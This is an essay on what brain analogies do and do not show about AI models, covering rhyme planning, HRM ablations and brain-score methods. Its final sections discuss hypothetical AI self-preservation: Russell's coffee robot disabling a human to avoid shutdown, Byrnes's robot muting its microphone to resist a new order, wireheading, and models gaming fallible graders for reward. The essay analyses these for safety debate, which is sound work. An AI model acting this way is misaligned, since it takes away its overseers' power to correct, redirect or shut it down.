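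The evidence from a language model is more direct. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Because a language model produces one token at a time, the researchers expected it to write most of the line before choosing a rhyme.

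Researchers found that features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. They then changed these features to test their effect. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added "green", which doesn't rhyme, it wrote a different line that led up to "green", so the planned word affected the words that came before it.

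Claude 3.5 Haiku picked a rhyme a few words in advance, although nobody had built a planning module into it. This refutes the argument that a model can't plan at all because it has no part for planning. The model also wrote the couplet directly, without the reasoning traces that Karpathy compared to the prefrontal cortex. However, picking a rhyme takes far less planning than a month's work, and the experiment shows little about how far ahead a model can plan.

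### Testing for lasting memory

A brain part can still suggest a function worth testing for, as the hippocampus shows. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could still hold a conversation and learn new movements, but he could no longer form lasting memories of events. A language model in ordinary use has a similar limitation. It can follow a conversation, but its parameters stay fixed, so the conversation doesn't change how it starts the next one.

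This makes lasting learning after training a real question, whatever anyone calls it. One could test it by teaching an agent an unusual rule, such as Karpathy's way of combining results from several chips, and checking in a new session whether the agent follows it. An agent that saves notes to a file might pass. In February 2026 Karpathy described a new kind of software built around agents that adds, among other things, "a kind of persistence". But in the interview he had wanted a process that works a model's experience into its parameters, which he compared to what happens when people sleep.

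It is not yet clear how much difference that would make. Mowshowitz doubts that continual learning is as distinct an ability as Patel and Karpathy think, and expects better use of the context window to provide much of it. Changing the parameters also has problems. As Mahowald and colleagues point out, a model that learns who the new president is should also learn that the previous one is now a former president, without changing most of its other knowledge. A fair test would compare a system that keeps notes with one whose parameters are changed, and count the mistakes each makes a week later about facts that follow from what it learned.

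## "Brain-inspired" and "brain-like" as evidence about a model

Researchers also cite a model's connection to the brain in its favor. They call a design "brain-inspired" if they took ideas for it from neuroscience, and readers tend to credit its results to those ideas. They call a model "brain-like" if its activity can predict recordings from a brain, and readers tend to conclude that it works the way a brain does. Other researchers have tested the first inference by removing the parts based on neuroscience, and the second by trying to predict the model's activity from the brain recordings.

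### A slow module and a fast one

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a laboratory in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a model with only 27 million parameters that seemed to show how much AI could gain from copying the brain. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few before-and-after examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. HRM beat much larger language models, including OpenAI's o3-mini-high (34.5%) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 (21.2%). Discussions of it on X drew over 4 million views.

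HRM has two modules, each a small transformer with its own running state. The fast module updates its state several times while the slow state stays fixed, and then the slow module updates once:

*fast* ← *F*(*fast*, *slow* + *puzzle*), repeated *T* times

*slow* ← *S*(*slow*, *fast*), once

The model runs this cycle *N* times and then computes a proposed answer from the slow state. With *T* and *N* both set to 2, it makes four fast updates and two slow ones. An outer loop then either accepts the answer or runs the process again from the current states, up to 16 times. Wang and colleagues say the slow module does abstract planning and the fast one does detailed computation.

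Wang and colleagues cite three kinds of brain research for this design. Higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower areas do. Brain activity has slow and fast rhythms, such as theta waves (4 to 8 a second) and gamma waves (30 to 100 a second). The brain also has many feedback connections, which let it refine its first interpretations. They give biological reasons for smaller choices too. For example, they compare the decision to stop or continue with the way people switch between automatic and deliberate thinking. They concede in a footnote that the two modules are "conceptual abstractions" and don't correspond to particular brain rhythms.

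### Taking HRM apart

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tested the model in August 2025. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gives a score of 32% on 100 hidden tasks, compared with the claimed 41%. The drop was larger than usual, but ARC Prize still considered the result impressive for such a small model. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%.

ARC Prize then ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much the result depended on it.

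| Change | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Falls by about 5 points at most |
| Allow one pass of refinement by the outer loop instead of none | Rises by 13 points |
| Allow eight runs of the outer loop instead of one | Doubles |
| Train only on the 400 tasks used for evaluation, leaving out 560 others | Falls from 41% to 31% |

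The ordinary transformer did this well with untuned settings. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining gap. Without any refinement, the two designs did equally well. The slow and fast modules, which gave the model its name and most of its biological appeal, therefore contributed little.

The outer loop mattered much more, but mostly during training. ARC Prize took a model trained with up to 16 runs of the loop and let it answer after a single run. It scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with a single run. This doesn't fit the biological explanation very well. Feedback in the brain is supposed to help by refining an interpretation as it forms, but here most of the benefit remained when the model couldn't refine its answer.

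HRM trains on the examples from the tasks it will face, though not on the test grids, and learns a code for each task. It then answers using that code, without the examples in its input, so it can't attempt a task whose code is new to it. The language models it beat were solving a different problem, because they had to work out each rule from examples in their input.

HRM's developers told ARC Prize that, in earlier versions, showing the model the examples had worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but that using codes worked significantly better with as little data as ARC provides. That is a reasonable defence of the codes, but it is irrelevant to whether the two modules matter.

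### The same loop without the biology

*Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), an independent study with almost the same title as the original paper, found that a version with only the fast module did about as well as the full HRM. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced both modules with a single two-layer network. This Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million parameters, about a quarter as many as HRM, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-1, the comparable HRM score is the original 40.3%, not the 32% on hidden tasks.

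TRM still keeps two states and updates one more often than the other. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) writes TRM's equations in almost the same form as HRM's, with one shared network in place of two. But *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the competition in which the TRM paper won first prize, explains the two states without biology. One state is the model's current answer, and the other holds its intermediate work. The model revises the intermediate work several times, then uses it to revise the answer.

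HRM's modules might divide the work between a planner and a worker even if that division doesn't raise the score. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested this by interfering with each state while the model was solving a puzzle. In Sudoku, the solution seemed to take shape in the slow state. Freezing that state from the start lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points, while freezing the fast state made almost no difference.

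In mazes the roles were different. Rodrigues and Kang replaced a state partway through the computation with the corresponding state from another maze. From the fourth step on, replacing the fast state cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, but replacing the slow state did little until the final step. The fast state held most of the path, although the model still needed the slow state to produce its answer. The names "high-level" and "low-level" don't indicate these roles.

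Rodrigues and Kang also compared HRM with other designs on Sudoku. A transformer with a single state and a loop solved slightly more puzzles than HRM. Models without repeated refinement ended with more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong.

Ren and Liu (2026) found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that HRM can solve extremely hard Sudokus but sometimes fails one with a single empty cell. On very easy puzzles, it often reaches the right answer and then changes it to a wrong one, and it stayed stable only about 75% of the time. The reason is a training shortcut that Wang and colleagues had defended partly as biologically plausible. The shortcut relies on the model no longer changing its state once it has the answer, but HRM was trained only on hard puzzles, which gave it little training in doing this.

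Ren and Liu fixed the problem by adding partly solved puzzles to the training data, an idea they took from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. They then gave HRM more attempts at each puzzle, using altered copies of the puzzle and several versions of the model. Together these changes raised its score on the hard Sudokus from 55.0% to 96.9%.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses instead of reasoning, because its error on a hard puzzle usually stays flat for many steps and then drops suddenly to zero. Rodrigues and Kang describe the same model as refining its solution step by step. Both descriptions can fit the data, because the sudden drops come at different steps on different puzzles, and averaging over many puzzles smooths them out. Ren and Liu's own averaged curves fall smoothly, and the improvement that Rodrigues and Kang measured is also an average.

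HRM is weak evidence that the brain is a good place to look for ideas, though it may well be one, as it was for convolutional networks. Feedback loops were one of the three ideas Wang and colleagues took from the brain, and the loop did turn out to matter. But ARC Prize notes that an earlier design, the Universal Transformer, already had a loop around a transformer and a way to decide when to stop. Wang and colleagues also gave a biological reason for nearly every component, so they would have had one for whichever component turned out to work.

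### How a model gets a brain score

Researchers usually call a model "brain-like" because it predicts brain activity well. *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) describes a typical procedure, which uses recordings from 168 sites in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area that helps to recognise objects and lies near the end of the visual pathway.

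1. Researchers show the monkeys 3,200 images, 50 times each, and average each site's responses to each image.
2. They run the same images through the model and record the activity of every unit in one layer.
3. For each site, they use four-fifths of the images to find a weight for every unit, so that the weighted sum of the units' activity comes as close as possible to the site's response. A penalty discourages large weights.
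4. They use these weights to predict the site's responses to the remaining images, and repeat the process until every image has served as a test.
5. They compare the predictions with the recordings and correct for noise.

The last step adjusts the correlation between predicted and actual responses for noise in the recordings. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and the recordings have a reliability of 0.8, where 1 would mean no noise. If the model's activity has no noise, the score is 0.6² ÷ 0.8 = 0.45, which means the model explains 45% of the variation it could possibly explain.

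The best-known early result came from Daniel Yamins and colleagues, who used a network that sorted images into categories. According to *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence between the Human Brain and Artificial Neural Networks*, a review, the network accounted for more than 54% of the variance in responses from the visual cortex of macaques. Nobody had trained it on brain data, so the result suggested that learning to recognise objects leads a network to a solution something like the brain's. Researchers have since built Brain-Score, a platform that ranks models by how well they predict neural responses, as The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes.

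The score depends on the mapping as well as the model. A layer can have thousands of units, and the fitting step can combine them in whatever way best predicts each site. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* shows how much this freedom matters. Some areas of the human brain respond mainly to faces, bodies or places, and models have units that respond mainly to the same categories. These units were neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions of the matching brain areas. The researchers tested this by refitting the mapping, first with all of these units removed and then with these units alone.

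### Predicting the model from the brain

If a model and a brain work alike, each should predict the other's activity. Imagine a model with three units, A, B and C, whose activities are unrelated, and a brain with two recorded neurons. One neuron's response equals A + B and the other's equals A − B. The model predicts both neurons perfectly, so its usual score is 100%. In the other direction, half the sum of the neurons' responses gives A and half the difference gives B, but C can't be predicted from the recordings. The reverse score is 100% for two units and zero for the third, an average of 67%.

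Sabine Muzellec, Kohitij Kar and colleagues at York University in Toronto applied this test to real models. According to the university's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and faces, against natural backgrounds. They added 300 pictures of the same objects in other styles, such as outlines and drawings. An earlier conference summary, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), reports recordings from 288 sites in two macaques and describes the asymmetry in four well-known image models, including a vision transformer.

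Models that scored well at predicting the monkeys' neural responses explained about 50% of the variance, according to the abstract of *Reverse Predictivity*, but many of the models' units could not be predicted from the recordings. A few hundred recording sites are a tiny sample of the cortex, so the missing information might be in neurons that nobody recorded. To check this, the researchers predicted each monkey's neurons from the other's. Prediction worked equally well in both directions, so the small sample can't easily explain the asymmetry between models and monkeys. Some of the unpredictable units could still match another part of the brain.

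Muzellec and Kar compared the tenth of units that the recordings predicted best with the tenth predicted worst. They found that the best-predicted units more accurately predicted how well macaques and 80 human participants told objects apart.

Kar concludes that models solve visual tasks partly with "internal strategies that the brain may not use". The evidence supports the cautious "may", because a model doesn't necessarily rely on a unit that has no match in the recordings, and some of the unmatched units could be nearly idle. Removing them and measuring how well the model still recognises objects would help to show whether it relies on them.

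A reverse score can mislead too. Kostousov and colleagues changed how they trained an image model so that its activity varied along fewer dimensions, without giving it any brain data. Its reverse score rose from 12% to 29%. They describe the drop in the usual score as modest, but their other figures suggest it was large. The harmonic mean of the two scores, an average that stays low if either score is low, rose from about 20% to 31%, so the usual score must have fallen from around 60% to about 33%. When a model's activity varies along fewer dimensions, there is less to predict from the brain recordings, so its reverse score can improve even if the model doesn't work more like a brain.

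### Grid cells on demand

Another kind of evidence for brain-likeness is a unit that resembles a known type of brain cell. Grid cells, which help animals keep track of where they are, each fire at many places that form a regular triangular pattern. Several groups trained networks on navigation and found units with similar patterns. This suggested that grid cells are the natural solution to the problem, one that both evolution and training produce.

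Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete at MIT tested this by training more than 11,000 networks with different settings. Trafton reports in *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain* that very few networks produced grid-like activity unless the researchers imposed specific constraints that biological systems don't have. For example, the answers the network learned to give had to represent location in a particular way. Schaeffer said researchers had needed to "bake in" the result.

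The resemblance in the earlier work was real. But if, as the study suggests, only a narrow range of settings produces grid cells, and researchers know what they are looking for, finding grid cells mostly reflects how the researchers chose the settings and doesn't show that learning to navigate leads to them. This is also a reason to be cautious about the grid-like units in the modified transformer that Whittington, Warren and Behrens compared to the hippocampus, although their main argument was mathematical.

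Khona concludes, more positively, that models can give a brain-like solution if researchers use the correct constraints. That makes models useful for testing which constraints matter, a more modest use than discovering how the brain works by training a network and examining its internals.

### Captions, sentence length and other shortcuts

A model can also predict brain activity because both respond to the same simple feature. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) shows this with language models that have never processed an image. Some researchers had found that such models, given only captions, could predict activity in the visual cortex of people looking at the pictures, and had suggested that language might partly organise human vision.

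The new study compared four people with six macaques looking at the same 1,000 captioned images. Language models predicted activity in the visual cortex of both species in much the same pattern, even though macaques have no language. A likely explanation is that captions describe what is in a picture. Images with similar captions tend to contain similar things, so they tend to produce similar responses in any brain that recognises those things.

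Predictions of how people's brains respond to language have a similar problem. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined three widely used sets of brain recordings. Brain signals drift slowly, so sentences read close together in time produce similar recordings whatever the sentences mean. If researchers randomly split the sentences into fitting and test sets, many test sentences will have been read close in time to sentences in the fitting set. With this random split, a feature that recorded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did.

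Feghhi and colleagues then kept neighbouring sentences together and examined one of the three sets closely. Untrained language models had scored surprisingly well on it, but they explained nothing beyond the length of a sentence and its position in the passage. Most of a trained model's score came from those two features and the meanings of individual words, while context and sentence structure added only a little. Part of the similarity was therefore genuine, but most of it reflected features much simpler than a shared way of processing language.

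### The case for models that predict

Even so, researchers have not given up on such models. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that well-funded teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in foundation models of the brain, large networks trained on brain recordings instead of text. In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body too.

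One argument supporters make is that these models work for brains they have not seen. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* argues that if a model can learn from the activity of different animals, their brains must share a common structure. The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* reports that a recent model, TRIBE v2, predicted the average response of a group of new people better than most individual members' responses did, although its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the group's responses on the cleanest recordings. In simulated experiments, it also reproduced well-known findings, such as an area that responds to faces.

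A predictive model can be useful even if it works differently from the brain. Andreas Tolias, a neuroscientist at Stanford, calls such models "digital twins" and argues in *Foundation models and digital twins of the brain* that they allow experiments on a scale that would be impossible in living brains. Researchers can test millions of images on the model and then show only the most promising ones to an animal. In one case described in the review of brain scores, Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design images that made neurons in a monkey's visual cortex fire 39% faster than any natural image had.

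Designing images is also a harder test than predicting responses to existing ones. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models seemed equally good at predicting brain activity, but their performance differed when researchers used them to create images meant to set neurons' firing to precise levels. A model that relies on a coincidence in the original images is likely to fail this test, because the new images may not contain it.

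Some defenders think a better mapping between model and brain would deal with much of the criticism. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), from a Stanford group that includes Yamins, uses the kind of mapping needed to predict one animal's brain activity from another's. This limits the freedom that let researchers predict the face area without any face units. Some critics claim that researchers must choose between predicting the brain well and getting its mechanism right. The study found no inherent conflict between the two, but a model with the wrong mechanism can still get a high score.

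Critics reply that a model can predict something well without explaining it. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a transformer that learned to predict the movements of planets from simulated orbits but did not find the laws that govern them. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick told The Brown Daily Herald in *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026) that "you can't explain one black box with another black box." This is a little too pessimistic, since researchers can record and alter every unit in a model, which they can't do in a brain. CATNIP Lab's *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* objects that a model of brain recordings alone leaves out the continuous exchange between brain, body and environment that produces behaviour.

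Muzellec criticises the usual scores but not the models. In the summary of a talk, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, she calls artificial networks "our strongest mechanistic hypotheses of brain function". She also reports that making models larger improved the usual score but lowered the reverse score, while training them on several behaviourally meaningful tasks improved both. Her position is consistent with these results because the best available hypothesis can still be wrong in important ways.

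The label also matters for AI safety. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) calls humans an attractive model for safe AI because people cope well with unfamiliar conditions, explore the world safely and understand what others mean. A brain score based on responses to pictures of bears and chairs doesn't measure any of these strengths, so a high score doesn't show that a model has them. A developer who wants a model to cope with unfamiliar conditions would learn more by testing it in such conditions.

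## Reward and the "old brain": inferring what an AI will want

People use brain words to predict what an AI system will try to do, as well as what it can do. Some argue that fear and the urge to dominate come from ancient parts of the brain, and that AI copies only the cortex, so it will have no wish to survive or to rule. Others argue that developers train AI systems with "reward", and that animals will do almost anything for reward, so a clever enough AI will seize control of its own reward and fight off anyone who interferes.

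### A map has no destination

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld computer company Palm and later the neuroscience company Numenta, makes the fullest case for the reassuring view in *A Thousand Brains* (Hawkins, 2021). He divides the human brain into the neocortex, or "new brain", and the "old brain", which is everything else. The neocortex takes up about 70% of the brain's volume and learns a model of the world. The old brain runs the body's basic functions and produces emotions and the desires to survive and reproduce.

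Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map. A general can use a map to plan a massacre and a trader can use the same map to plan a sales trip, but neither aim is in the map. He thinks fear of death arises when the old brain detects a threat and releases hormones, so a machine with only the equivalent of a neocortex would not care if someone shut it down or scrapped it.

He also thinks nobody will add such fears by accident, because they would be harder to build than intelligence. In his theory, the neocortex consists of many copies of one small circuit. The old brain has many organs, each with its own design. One of these is the amygdala, which Karpathy listed among the parts AI is missing.

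People who worry about AI sometimes point to indigenous peoples who felt secure until better-armed foreigners arrived. Hawkins replies that two old-brain drives, greed and the desire for dominance, caused the destruction, and that technology only helped. He adds that introduced germs, which have no intelligence, killed more people than the invaders did. But germs have no old brain either, so the example also shows that something can do enormous harm without fear or greed. Hawkins deals with this by treating self-replication as a separate danger.

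In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador reached a similar conclusion from evolution instead of anatomy. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors. Intelligence is an adaptation that, they wrote, "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do." Female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. They take this as a sign that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

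Both versions are right to separate ability from aim. A model's score on a chemistry exam doesn't show what it will do with the chemistry. But Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, found a gap in the evolutionary version in his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. Evolution leads to a survival instinct, but that doesn't mean there will be none without evolution, because something else might produce one.

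Language models learn to predict text written by people, all of whom had old brains. Much of that text describes people who want to live, and some of it describes fictional computers that want the same. Even without anything like a hypothalamus, a model could learn from this text to act as if it wanted to live, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes without a planning module.

### Fetching the coffee

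The best-known reply to Hawkins, LeCun and Zador is that a machine doesn't need instincts to seek survival and control over its surroundings, because both usually help it achieve whatever goal it has. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because many different goals converge on the same means. In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023), Geoffrey Hinton calls getting more control a "very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals". He applied the same reasoning to survival in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), arguing that an intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will work out that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

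The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the argument to LeCun and Zador in a public Facebook exchange, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy problem in which a robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot can press a button that disables the human.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 10%. A robot that goes straight for the coffee gets 0.9 on average. A robot that first presses the button removes that risk and gets 1, so pressing it is the best policy, even though nobody gave the robot any fear, hatred or desire for power.

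Russell said this holds for any chance of being switched off, "however small", but that is true only if pressing the button doesn't reduce the expected reward. Suppose it lowers the reward by 0.05, because it takes time or because other people may retaliate. Pressing is then worth 0.95, which is still more than the 0.9 for going straight for the coffee. But if the chance of being switched off is only 1%, going straight for the coffee is worth 0.99, and the robot leaves the human alone. Zador's main objection was similar. He said that killing people is risky for any robot that isn't omnipotent, and so is rarely the best plan. He is right that the risk weakens the motive, but it doesn't remove it, and the risk falls as the machine becomes more capable.

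LeCun also argued that the robot's interest in surviving ends once it has delivered the coffee. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that they can add new terms to the objective when problems appear. If that fails, he said, a second machine built only to stop the first would win. He also thought that subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in objectives, and cited as evidence the orangutan, which is clever but solitary and doesn't seek to dominate.

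LeCun mentioned that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell responded that a company full of capable people had therefore given a very powerful system the wrong objective, which LeCun had said only the stupid would do. LeCun could reply that Facebook had noticed the mistake and changed the objective. Yoshua Bengio, who was moderating, concluded that the dispute was about whether people can get a machine's objectives right, and suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success while Russell was not.

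By that point the argument had shifted from instincts to whether engineers can specify objectives and correct them in time. That is an engineering question, and the history of primates is little help in answering it.

Other critics think the coffee argument misunderstands intelligence. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that a person asked to get a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources. That is true, but people have many other goals that doing so would disrupt. They do take the small precautions that the argument predicts, such as keeping hold of their wallet, and they don't need a specific instinct to do so.

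In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that instrumental convergence itself rests on a false analogy. He thinks it treats AI too much like an evolved organism, because properly designed systems have conditional goals that people control from outside. Russell's calculation uses only a reward and some probabilities, although some people who make the argument may well picture an animal. Boudry's conclusion also depends on the systems being "properly designed", which raises Bengio's question again.

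The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues, more fundamentally, that a system cares about something only if it has to keep itself in existence. A cell must take in food or it falls apart, so things are good or bad for it. A language model's output has no effect on whether the model continues to exist. On this view, concern for survival has to come first, so a machine can't derive it as a subgoal from an errand. A robot that had this concern might ask to postpone the errand because it was overheating.

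Di Paolo may be right about caring, but a robot that disables people to protect the coffee is dangerous whether or not it cares. Mitchell similarly grants that systems with access to a bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

### Somebody has to write the judge

Steven Byrnes accepts most of Hawkins's picture of the brain but draws the opposite conclusion about safety. He argues that the neocortex isn't really new, because birds and reptiles have closely related structures. He instead distinguishes a part of the brain that learns from scratch, which includes the cortex, hippocampus and amygdala, from a part that steers it, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. He agrees that the learning part has no goals of its own, but he thinks this is the problem, because a useful machine needs goals and someone has to supply them.

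Hawkins himself includes some equivalents of the old brain in his recipe for an intelligent machine, among them basic movements, safety behaviours and motivations. He points out that nobody would want construction robots sent to Mars to lie in the sun all day charging their batteries. He thinks designers will have to make a deliberate effort to add motivations, and sees no reason why they would add bad ones.

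Byrnes asks what code they would write. In his version of Hawkins's scheme, the cortex proposes plans and a simpler part, which he calls the judge, approves or rejects them. The judge has to be fairly simple, because a judge with a model of the world would need goals of its own. But a simple judge has no concept of a Mars colony. If the robot needs lubricant for a gear in an oxygen machine, the judge must approve a search for lubricant without having a concept of lubricant. Byrnes thinks brains solve this by passing value backwards. Once the colony counts as good, an oxygen machine that leads to the colony in a plan comes to count as good too, and so on down to the lubricant.

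This arrangement can go wrong in two ways. First, the designers may give the judge the wrong rule. If a company's AI chief executive has a judge that rewards only a higher share price, the judge will also reward hacking the stock exchange to raise it. Second, the rule may be right, but the values the machine has learned may drift away from it. Byrnes's example is Hawkins, whose book describes how the neocortex can thwart the old brain and recommends doing so. Hawkins is delighted that his own cortex can override the part that was supposed to set its goals, but he doesn't expect the same problem in a machine.

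Byrnes also uses the judge to show how Russell's robot would reason. Its owner is about to change the order from coffee to tea. The robot imagines hearing the new order and never fetching the coffee, and the judge, which still has the old goal, rejects that future. The robot then thinks of switching off its microphone, and the judge approves. Byrnes doesn't claim that every objective has this result, since a robot that wanted to do whatever its owner currently wants would switch to tea. But he says nobody yet knows how to install such a goal reliably.

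Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on brain anatomy. Any system that pursues goals got them from somewhere, and one can ask whether its designers intended them. But today's language models don't closely match his diagram, because no component approves their plans while people use them. The nearest equivalent is the reward that developers use in training, which is also the subject of the alarming argument.

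### Rats at the lever

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats press a lever that delivered a brief current. Some rats pressed it hundreds of times an hour when the electrode was in certain places. In later experiments, some starving rats kept pressing the lever instead of eating.

Science fiction writers called the human version "wireheading", and AI researchers adopted the term for a machine that takes control of its own reward signal. The argument is that reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise reward, so a system that understands its situation will see that the surest way to get reward is to seize whatever produces it, as the rats did. It would then want to stop anyone from taking that control away.

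The comparison with pleasure is doubtful even for rats. Neuroscientists later found that stimulating some of the same regions makes rats eat more but doesn't make them show more signs of enjoying the food, so an animal can work hard for something it doesn't especially like.

For machines, what the reward does during training matters more. In the rat experiment, the current reached the rat's brain, and the rat could feel or at least detect it and learn to expect it. The word "reward" implies that a model receives something in the same way.

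### What the reward multiplies

The simplest method of this kind is a policy-gradient update, known as REINFORCE. The policy is the model's rule for choosing actions, and it gives a probability to each action *a* in each situation *s*. After the model acts and a grader returns a reward *R*, the training program changes the parameters *θ* by

Δ*θ* = *α* × *R* × ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*)

Here *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability the model gave to the action it took. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely, and *α*, the learning rate, is a small number the developers choose.

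Take a robot with one parameter that either puts a piece of rubbish in the bin or leaves it on the floor. It chooses the bin with probability 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*θ*). At *θ* = 0 that is 50%. For this formula the gradient after choosing the bin is one minus the probability, or 0.5. Suppose the robot chooses the bin, the reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. Then

Δ*θ* = 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25

and the robot will choose the bin about 56% of the time from now on.

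| Reward after choosing the bin | Change in *θ* | New probability of choosing the bin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 56% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −1 | −0.25 | 44% |

The reward, *R*, appears in the formula only as a multiplier. Doubling it has the same effect as doubling the learning rate for that step, so Turner compares reward to a learning rate set separately for each piece of data. The robot's input is its camera's view of the rubbish and the bin. *R* goes to the program that adjusts the robot's parameter, and nothing in the formula passes it to the robot itself. If the developers stopped computing rewards, the robot would keep using the bin 56% of the time.

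Training a language model this way works much the same. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token. When the answer is finished, a grader, such as a program that tests the model's code, returns a number that scales the change for every token in the answer. Practical versions usually subtract the expected reward from that number first, somewhat as dopamine cells in the brain signal the difference between expected and actual reward.

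Training with this formula could still produce a machine that seeks reward. On average, the updates push the parameters towards behaviour that earns more reward. Suppose the robot can also reach the button that delivers its reward, and presses it once in a thousand tries. Over 100 tries, there is roughly a 10% chance that it presses the button at all. If it does, and a press brings a reward of 10, the same one-parameter formula raises the probability of pressing from 0.1% to about 13% in a single step. Whether the robot learns to press the button therefore depends on what it happens to do during training.

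### Turner's argument and the replies

Turner based an influential essay on this, *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022). He argued that models trained by policy-gradient methods will probably not come to value reward above all else, because reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. When a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in the bin, its computations at the time were probably about rubbish and bins, not reward, so training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up.

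Suppose this robot later becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. Pressing it would strengthen the robot's tendency to press buttons, so less rubbish would reach the bin. A robot that cares about binning rubbish therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much as a person who loves their children has a reason not to try heroin. Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can understand what pressing it would do.

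He blames the word "reward" for much of the confusion and suggests replacing it with "cognition-updater", which few people would assume a machine wants. Drew McDermott's G0034 is the same remedy.

Training selects for models that get a lot of reward, which is one argument that reward must be what they want. Turner answers that evolution selected for animals that spread their genes, and people mostly don't care about spreading their genes. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always goes with it. If the goal in a training maze is the only red object, a model that wants to reach red things gets as much reward as one that wants reward.

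The other argument comes from theorems that certain learning methods end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Those proofs assume the learner tries everything often enough. A person who learned that way would have to try every drug, including those on the other side of the world, and a robot would have to try driving off a cliff.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of language models from human feedback, objected in the comments. He argued that a model that picks the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outscore one that tries to complete the task, so training should come to favour it. The strength of this objection depends on how often the grader makes mistakes. If the grader is wrong on 5% of tasks, a model that aims for reward can score 100% where one that tries to complete the task scores 95%, and training will keep favouring the first. This advantage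 nearly disappears if the grader is almost never wrong, but real graders are wrong fairly often.

Byrnes would soften Turner's claim to say that a trained agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward, because an agent that already wants something else may avoid the experiences that would change what it wants. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on a related forum, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning methods. Reward is plainly the target for a system that predicts the reward from each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction, because its designers built it that way. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods without such planning.

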